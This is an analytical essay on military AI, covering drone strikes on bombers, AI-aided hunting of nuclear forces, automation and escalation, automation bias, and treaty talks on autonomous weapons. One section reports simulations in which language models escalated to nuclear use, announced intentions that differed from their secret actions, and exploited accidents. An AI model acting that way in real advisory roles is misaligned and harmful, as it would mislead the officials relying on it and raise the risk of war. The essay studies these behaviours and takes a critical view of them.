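On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SSU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small FPV drones. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains the method. Agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases. The SSU opened the roofs by remote control, and 117 drones costing $600 to $1,000 each took off close to their targets. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SSU also planned to attack a fifth base, Ukrainka, but the munitions exploded on the way there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

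Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* put the number of aircraft hit at 41, most of them beyond repair. American officials thought Ukraine had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A German general estimated that the attack had damaged about a tenth of Russia's strategic bombers, according to Arab News' *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers, Germany says* (2025). Russia's deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them (Reuters, 2025), but satellite photographs of wrecked aircraft at Belaya make this hard to believe.

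AI seems to have played a small part in Operation Spiderweb. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) said it had combined autonomous algorithms with manual control, and that some drones switched to a planned route "using AI" after losing their signal. An ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route, and the drones carried a widely used one, ArduPilot. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot kept them stable despite the delays. The head of the SSU said that each pilot had been assigned a particular aircraft to attack, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025).

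The drones may also have had terminal guidance. CSIS reports that Ukrainian planners studied Soviet bombers in museums to find their weak points, and thinks images of them probably helped to train recognition software. But it adds that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike, and the Washington think tank CEPA found "no direct evidence" that AI vision guided the final dives. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* argues that the flight patterns look like machine control and that no operators were close enough to fly the drones. However, operators did not need to be close, because they could fly the drones over mobile networks. On the available evidence, people chose the targets, and the drones were at most semi-autonomous.

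The attack is strong evidence that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft on the ground, with or without AI, but much weaker evidence that they could set off a nuclear war. Most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine didn't attack, although the Security Service of Ukraine later boasted in *June 1, 2025* of having destroyed part of the Russian "nuclear triad". Russia responded with record drone and missile attacks on Ukraine (Harvard Gazette, *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes*, 2025), but not with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and it wanted to stop the bombers from launching conventional missiles at its cities.

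Preparing the operation also took a year and a half, so no government could improvise one during a week-long crisis. But a government could plant the drones years earlier, and its rival could never be sure it hadn't. Concrete aircraft shelters would help. Egypt built hundreds after 1967 and lost few aircraft on the ground in the next war.

### Hunting mobile missiles

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy far more than its bombers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways AI might help. Autonomous weapons could attack command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly, and AI-based intelligence could make hidden missiles and submarines easier to find. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that the attacker would have to find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers simultaneously, while also preventing the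 victim from firing as soon as its sensors detected the attack.

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Radar satellites can detect these launchers through cloud and darkness, and optical satellites can then identify them. The Cipher Brief describes this combination as a threat to the launchers' survival. Software can search the images far faster than people can. But if a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 13 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 560 square kilometres. An armed drone circling overhead would avoid the delay, but it would have to survive for hours over Russia or China.

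Israel came closest to eliminating an opponent's missile launchers in June 2025. It said it had destroyed at least half of Iran's launchers in 12 days, using drones for some of the hunting. But Israel had first gained control of much of Iran's airspace, and Iran was still firing missiles on the last day. That result would be a disaster in a nuclear war, though a success in a conventional one, because the surviving launchers could fire nuclear missiles. If a country has 100 launchers and each has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, at least one would survive almost two times in three. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A shared weakness, such as a single command link, could put all of them out of action at once.

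The defender can use decoys, tunnels and jammers, and software can help it hide as well as help the attacker search. A greater weakness may be that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, as pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so an attacker that struck without warning wouldn't need to track them. In a crisis the defender would send the launchers out onto the roads, which would make them safer. But its rival might mistake the move for preparation to attack, and would know that its best chance to destroy them was disappearing.

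### Hunting submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, because seawater blocks radio waves and most light. Searchers mainly listen for them with passive sonar, which picks up sound without sending any out. An underwater drone that could hear a quiet submarine five kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take nearly 13,000 drones. If quieter engines reduced the distance to one kilometre, it would take more than 300,000.

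Chokepoints are easier to watch. At the same two distances, a line across a 1,000-kilometre gap would need 100 or 500 sensors. Horowitz cites the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain as a place where sensors could give early warning of a passing submarine. But a seabed sensor only records that the submarine went by. Underwater gliders can stay at sea for months, but they move at about one kilometre an hour, so a submarine on patrol easily outruns them. Faster drones drain their batteries sooner. A drone that finds a submarine must surface to report by radio or send the message by sound, which is slow and may give the drone away. The French institute Ifri (2026) likewise finds that uneven progress in the necessary technologies still limits what underwater drones can do.

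A report published by the ANU School of Cybernetics (2020) argued that the task of keeping submarines hidden might become "insuperable". More recently, David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, has pointed to satellites that look for faint ripples and temperature differences on the ocean surface, and to better magnetic sensors. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks AI could combine such data and make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s.

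Sanchez (2026) is much more sceptical in the most detailed recent study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes passive sonar offered a real but gradual improvement. Sanchez concluded that none of these technologies seriously threatens today's survivable submarine forces in the near term.

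Not every country's missile submarines are survivable today. American ones can disappear into the open ocean, but according to Stefanick (2025), Russian and Chinese ones stay fairly close to home because American attack submarines could detect them as they left port. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's current missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones and unlikely to survive a war. It also casts doubt on the survivability of China's missile silos, because China had only three early-warning satellites. A small improvement in sonar could therefore matter much more to China than to the United States.

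### Belief and capability

Leaders act on what they believe about their forces, which may be wrong. Suppose a country loses 5 units if it strikes first and nothing if neither side attacks. If its rival strikes first, it loses 6 if its submarines survive and 26 if they don't. A government that is 95 percent sure its submarines would survive expects to lose 7 if attacked, so striking first reduces its expected loss only if it puts the chance of an attack above 71 percent. If it comes to believe the submarines have only an even chance of surviving, the expected loss from an attack rises to 16 and the threshold falls to 31 percent, even though the submarines are as safe as before. A rival can also attack because it overestimates its own sensors.

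*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A navy would hide an ability to track enemy submarines, and might claim to have one when it didn't. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with official approval, have described a detection system that would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Analysts at RUSI treat such claims with caution. Altmann and Sauer write that an American proposal to use stealthy drones for missile defence was reportedly enough to alarm Russia. They expect swarms to have the same effect on nuclear powers, even if nobody is very confident that a disarming strike would work.

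However, a government that fears its forces are vulnerable may make them harder to attack instead of using them. During the Cold War, the US Navy often followed Soviet missile submarines. As Moscow learned how exposed they were, partly from a spy in the US Navy, it built quieter ones and kept many of them in defended waters near home. Those changes took years, and a government that discovered such a weakness during a crisis wouldn't have that much time.

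### Whether secure states automate less

A government could also respond to fear by automating its nuclear forces. In the 2026 article on strategic stability, Horowitz argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed and endurance, but it brings a risk of malfunction and a loss of control. A state that is sure it can retaliate has no good reason to accept that risk, because it gains little from a faster response, but a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept it. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States.

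The evidence so far is thin, as Horowitz says, but some of it fits the argument. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, mainly because of its nuclear mission. The Soviet Union, which feared a strike on its leadership, built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

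Russia is an awkward case for the theory. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weak conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation isn't the only factor. The theory is also hard to test without measuring a government's confidence separately from its behaviour, because otherwise one could conclude that any state that automates must have felt insecure.

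Secure states may have other reasons to automate. Horowitz notes that dictators often distrust their soldiers and might prefer software that can't refuse an order to launch. A government could also trust the technology too much. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because people had less control over them. That might appeal to a leader who wanted to win a confrontation, even if the country's submarines were safe.

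Some automation might calm a crisis. Horowitz allows that uncrewed bombers or submarines could stay out for months and make retaliation more certain for a country with few weapons, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. A system like Perimeter might have let Soviet leaders wait out a doubtful alarm, since they could expect retaliation even if they died. Such automation would also increase the danger of accidents. The United States, China, Britain and France have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

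If Horowitz is right, American efforts to track Chinese submarines may make the United States safer in a war, but they also give China a reason to launch sooner or to automate more. The remedy would be to leave China some forces that it can be sure will survive, which resembles Schelling's advice about an enemy's warning system. Navies would probably resist this, because part of their job is to find enemy submarines.

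## Unintended escalation between fast machines

A conflict can grow even if no government decides that it should. Autonomous weapons and decision-support software could cause such unintended escalation in three ways:

1. One weapon makes a mistake, such as attacking a patrol on the wrong side of a border, and the victims' government retaliates.
2. Two sides' weapons react to each other, and a small incident grows before commanders understand it.
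3. People trust a machine's warning or advice too much and order an attack themselves.

Governments have often tolerated single mistakes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but didn't fire back. People on both sides had time to work out what had happened, which they might not have if machines also controlled the response.

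### A border incident, second by second

Suppose countries A and B face each other across a river. A patrols its bank with unarmed drones, and its loitering munitions automatically attack any launcher that fires at them. B's loitering munitions follow the same rule, and its interceptor drones automatically attack any drone that crosses the river. One night, jamming throws off the navigation of one of A's patrol drones.

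| Second | What happens | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's drone drifts across the river | A's pilot, if the radio link works |
| 3 | B's software labels it an attack drone and launches an interceptor from 1.2 km away | B's supervisor has 20 seconds to call it off |
| 23 | The interceptor destroys the drone | Nobody is hurt, and A could accept the loss |
| 25 | A's software sends two munitions at the launcher, 3 km away | A's supervisor has 60 seconds to recall them |
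| 85 | The munitions kill three of B's soldiers | B's supervisor has 5 seconds to block a reply |
| 90 | B's software sends munitions at A's launcher, 6 km away | B's supervisor has two minutes to recall them |
| 210 | The munitions kill A's crew | The two governments, by telephone |

The software's decisions take only 10 of the 210 seconds. The weapons are in flight for the other 200, which is when people have most of their chances to intervene. The best chance comes at second 25, when A has lost only a machine. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, officers who had lost only a drone responded mildly. Requiring a person to approve any strike across the river might delay A by half a minute and give the launcher time to move.

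Recalling a weapon in flight requires a radio link, though, and this incident began with jamming. A could build munitions that abandon an attack unless someone confirms it during the flight, but B could then defeat them by jamming the confirmation.

Even at second 210, the two countries are not at war. The exchange would become a war only if other units joined in or leaders mistook it for a planned attack. The second possibility is quite plausible, because B's leaders would first hear that A had killed three soldiers, and might not learn until much later that B's own software had fired first, at an unarmed drone.

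### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

People who worry about a "flash war" often compare it to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Major share indices were already down more than 4 percent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to the regulators' report excerpted by TraderPlanet.

The regulators traced the fall to one large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that each minute the investor's program tried to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, however low the price fell. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold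 faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

Military systems could interact in a similar way. Each trading program followed a rule that made some sense by itself, but nobody had tested the programs together because firms keep their methods secret. Rival armies are even more secretive. The rule in the border example, "attack whoever fires at us", is also fairly sensible by itself, but it stops being sensible when both sides automate it.

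The comparison is weaker on how such an episode ends, because nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a battle and deaths cannot be reversed. In 2010 the futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures, called for more "deep breath mechanisms" like the five-second pause (Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*).

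Other differences make runaway escalation easier to contain in war than in a market. A trading program can send orders all day, but a battery with eight interceptors has to reload after eight shots. Weapons also take time to travel. A swarm flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is long enough to alert a senior commander. The crash is therefore a better guide to how a runaway exchange could start than to how far it would spread. The closest military parallels are probably cyberattacks, jamming and short-range missile defence, where actions take seconds or less.

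### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. It used hand-written rules instead of machine learning, so the shootdowns are evidence about automation and people's trust in it, not about learned targeting.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

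- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, so they were very broad.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
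- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. An American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed less than two weeks later. Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer who only wanted to prepare gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit an American F-18.

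John Hawley, an army psychologist, had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. After the war, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley mostly blames decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which was largely routine drills, didn't include this information. A Pentagon advisory board said heavy missile attacks would require so much automation (MIT Technology Review), but Iraq fired few missiles.

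American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

Neither shootdown caused a crisis, because the victims were allies. If a Patriot had destroyed a Russian jet in the same way, it might well have caused one. Friendly fire also has other causes. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, and early reports disagreed about whether a Patriot or a fighter jet was responsible (New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026)).

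### Trusting machines too much or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

The Cold War provides an example of each danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a better machine and pass on a false warning. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft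 as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The same study tested how future officers weigh AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

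The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analysed, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians.

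Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably inflated, because they counted people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't change their answer. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, and in many of those rounds the cadet may already have had the right answer.

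The study's results are encouraging about training, but they don't prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets already knew more about AI. A classroom exercise for a few bonus points is also very different from a minute in a Patriot control station. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

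An earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), found that automation bias was strongest among people who knew only a little about AI. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Much less is known about how officials would treat a rival's AI accident. Lin-Greenberg found that experts were more likely to retaliate for a deadly error by an AI than for one by a human analyst, which suggests that blaming the software would be a poor excuse.

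### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis, in which the United States, China and some of China's neighbours had many AI and autonomous systems. During the conflict, players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

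A player who hands control to a machine signals to the rival that any further provocation will bring an automatic response. This may deter the rival, but it also removes a person who could have stopped an accident from spreading. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the border example, B might hold its fire for a minute as a peaceful gesture, and A's software would have no rule for recognizing it.

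A single game shows very little about how often machine speed would cause escalation, since even an outcome that occurs in only one game in ten could occur in the first. RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems for comparison, and people decided how the imaginary machines would behave. RAND describes the report as exploratory and recommends more games. The game is useful as a demonstration of one way events could go wrong.

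### Language models as crisis advisers

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions. These experiments test possible advisers rather than weapon software such as a drone's detector, which finds vehicles in images and does not assess strategy. The simulations are relevant mainly because staff officers might ask a language model to assess a crisis or suggest responses, and then trust it too much.

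The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five off-the-shelf models play the governments of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the design with two simple, non-technical changes and found much less escalation, so at least part of the original result came from the set-up.

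In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Depending on the model, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

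Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which a player's action was occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, although it had already chosen a very severe nuclear action each time. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

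In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with different countries in the leading role. They asked each question five times. Depending on the model, nuclear threats or strikes made up 8 to 23 percent of answers to the escalation scenarios, but nuclear use stayed below 2 percent for every model.

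Both studies used GPT-5.2, so their different results can't be due only to the choice of models. Payne's games were long contests that one side had to win, and the models faced no real consequences, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. How readily a model chooses nuclear weapons in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, let alone in a real crisis.

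Inconsistency may be the more practical problem. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The share of nuclear options also varied by country, averaging 31 percent across models when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

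Neither study had human players for comparison. An earlier game about a Taiwan Strait crisis did, and its scenario included an automatic weapon that misfired and caused Chinese casualties. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses in that game could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

### Whether leaders will build in pauses

Horowitz doubts that armed forces would easily let fast machines cause unintended escalation. Leaders dislike limiting their own choices in a crisis, because they want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Militaries also want full control over their weapons, which gives them a reason to avoid any that might start an unwanted war. And tired or angry people make deadly mistakes, some of which software could prevent.

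This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be catastrophic and governments already have elaborate controls, and weaker for a battery commander told to protect troops from drones. But Horowitz also warns that if conventional war becomes so fast that a country fears losing within hours, its leaders may give local commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning. RAND's players gave up some control to send a message.

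Armies could still build pauses into their forces by requiring a person's approval for any strike across a border, or by limiting how many shots a battery fires before someone has to authorise more. They could also forbid automatic retaliation for the loss of an uncrewed machine, which would have ended the border incident at second 23.

Pauses have risks. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. There were no more friendly-fire incidents, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The earlier standby rule also shows that a pause can fail if the people using it don't understand exactly what will end it.

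A pause can work even if only one side adopts it. An exchange between two automatic systems continues only if each responds to the other, so if A's weapons wait for approval, the exchange stops there even if B's remain fully automatic. Waiting carries little risk for A when it has lost a patrol drone in peacetime. The risk is much larger when 20 hostile drones are half a minute away, and few commanders would want to wait then.

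## Proposals for a treaty

An army can build pauses into its own weapons, but only a treaty would legally oblige its rivals to do the same. The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties can add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them in war. That protocol binds only the states that join it, which numbered 111 in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the official documents in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. In November 2026 nearly 100 states wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the CCW's parties agreed only to work on a text until 2028 and to decide later whether it would be binding.

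### What the proposals would forbid

The simplest proposal is a ban on all autonomous weapons. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began with a similar demand. A complete ban would outlaw guns like the Phalanx, which are a navy's last defence against missiles, and few navies would give them up. The open letter of 2015 proposed a narrower ban that would have spared defensive weapons.

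Most governments that want a treaty now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody could control or use within the laws of war. For the others, users might have to limit the weapon to certain types of target, a small area and a few hours, and keep the ability to switch it off. A ban that covers only weapons nobody can use lawfully would add little, because using them is already illegal.

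The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict well enough, and on any that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording for the second ban, which would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and terrorists to acquire these weapons if armies develop them.

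The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and it may be full of commuters again by the time a weapon finds it. Because the rule restricts only what a weapon targets, a drone that hunts tanks could still kill their crews.

Some AI researchers are most worried about small anti-personnel weapons. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, helped make the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. Russell's main concern is that a few people could release a huge number of autonomous drones, whereas firing a million rifles takes a million people. If each drone packed into half a litre, more than 100,000 would fit in a large shipping container.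 A treaty could ban these weapons without banning larger ones by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge for any autonomous weapon.

| Weapon | Full ban | Two-tier approach | ICRC's rules | Ban on small anti-personnel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives at a target its pilot chose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Forbidden | Allowed with limits | Allowed with limits | Allowed |
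| Harpy attacking military radars | Forbidden | Allowed with limits | Allowed with limits | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts tanks | Forbidden | Allowed if predictable enough | Allowed if predictable enough | Allowed |
| Palm-sized drone that hunts people | Forbidden | Depends on the wording | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Civilian harm and arms racing

Most of these rules would protect civilians but do little about arms races. The two-tier approach limits how armies use autonomous weapons but not how many they own. The United States and China could each build a million tank-hunting drones without breaking its rules. Limits on the area where the weapons operate and a duty to supervise them could still make unintended escalation less likely, for example in a border incident like the one described earlier.

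The ICRC's rules are meant to protect people in war, but they allow attacks on missiles, radars and warships, among the targets an attacker has the most reason to destroy in a first strike. A swarm built to disarm a rival could comply fully with the rules and still make a crisis less stable. A government mainly worried about surprise attack would need different rules, perhaps on the range of swarms or on their use near nuclear forces.

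The ban on targeting people could matter more for the decision to go to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that leaders will use force more often once machines replace infantry. A machine barred from attacking people can't replace infantry in most fights or hold an occupied city. The ICRC's rule would therefore preserve some of the political deterrent to invasion, although air strikes and piloted drones would be as easy to use as before.

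A full ban would do the most to curb an arms race because it would remove the weapons each side fears. But it would also remove autonomous short-range interceptors, which mainly help the defence, and it would depend heavily on trust, since a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

The ban on small anti-personnel weapons is meant to prevent massacres and terrorism. It would barely affect the rivalry between major powers, whose planners care more about ships, aircraft and missiles, so it may be the easiest of the four for those powers to accept. This is uncertain, though, while small drones dominate the front in Ukraine.

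### Where the states stand

The United States opposes a binding treaty. In 2023 the State Department said it was not the right time to negotiate one, and American officials feared that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The United States repeated its preference for a non-binding text in a working paper of 4 November 2026. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, Washington argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

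Russia also thinks existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate accepted that human control helps armies obey the law but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Russia considers the CCW the best forum and calls discussions elsewhere counterproductive.

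Israel also opposed a binding treaty at the November conference, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). Israel has long argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks more precise. India has called a treaty premature and wants any talks to stay in the CCW. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for a binding instrument even though India is a member.

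British governments have generally considered existing law adequate but avoid blocking talks. In September the UK delegate praised the expert group's work and asked for a new mandate with "broad support", but did not say whether the result should be binding.

The states that want a treaty are a varied group. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 of them, including Germany, Italy and the nuclear powers France and Pakistan. Pakistan has an interest in limits because it faces a larger and richer rival in India.

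### China's narrow definition

China has supported a ban since 2018, but on a definition that would cover almost nothing. It set out five traits in a position paper that year and used them again in 2022 to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of the conditions and the target.
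5. It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon with all five traits would be useless to most armies, and the fourth trait alone would make it illegal. The Harpy and the tank-hunting drone fall outside the definition because they search for particular kinds of target. A naval mine comes closer, since nobody can recall it and it can strike any side's ships, but it doesn't learn. In 2018 Chinese diplomats also said that they supported a ban on using such weapons, not on developing them.

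China may have reasons for favouring a narrow definition beyond keeping its options open, since a narrow ban is easier to agree on and avoids disputes over civilian technology. But an ordinary off switch would take a weapon outside the definition. China's support for a ban on these terms is therefore poor evidence that it would accept limits on the drones it is building.

### From expert meetings to a deadline

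In 2013, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. A push for treaty negotiations failed at the 2021 Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years.

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban those that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all others. That November, the CCW's member states gave their expert group a less ambitious task. The group had three years to draw up, by consensus, a list of what a future instrument might contain, and the states did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

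Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show where governments stand. The figures below come from the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
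| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the list of elements | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
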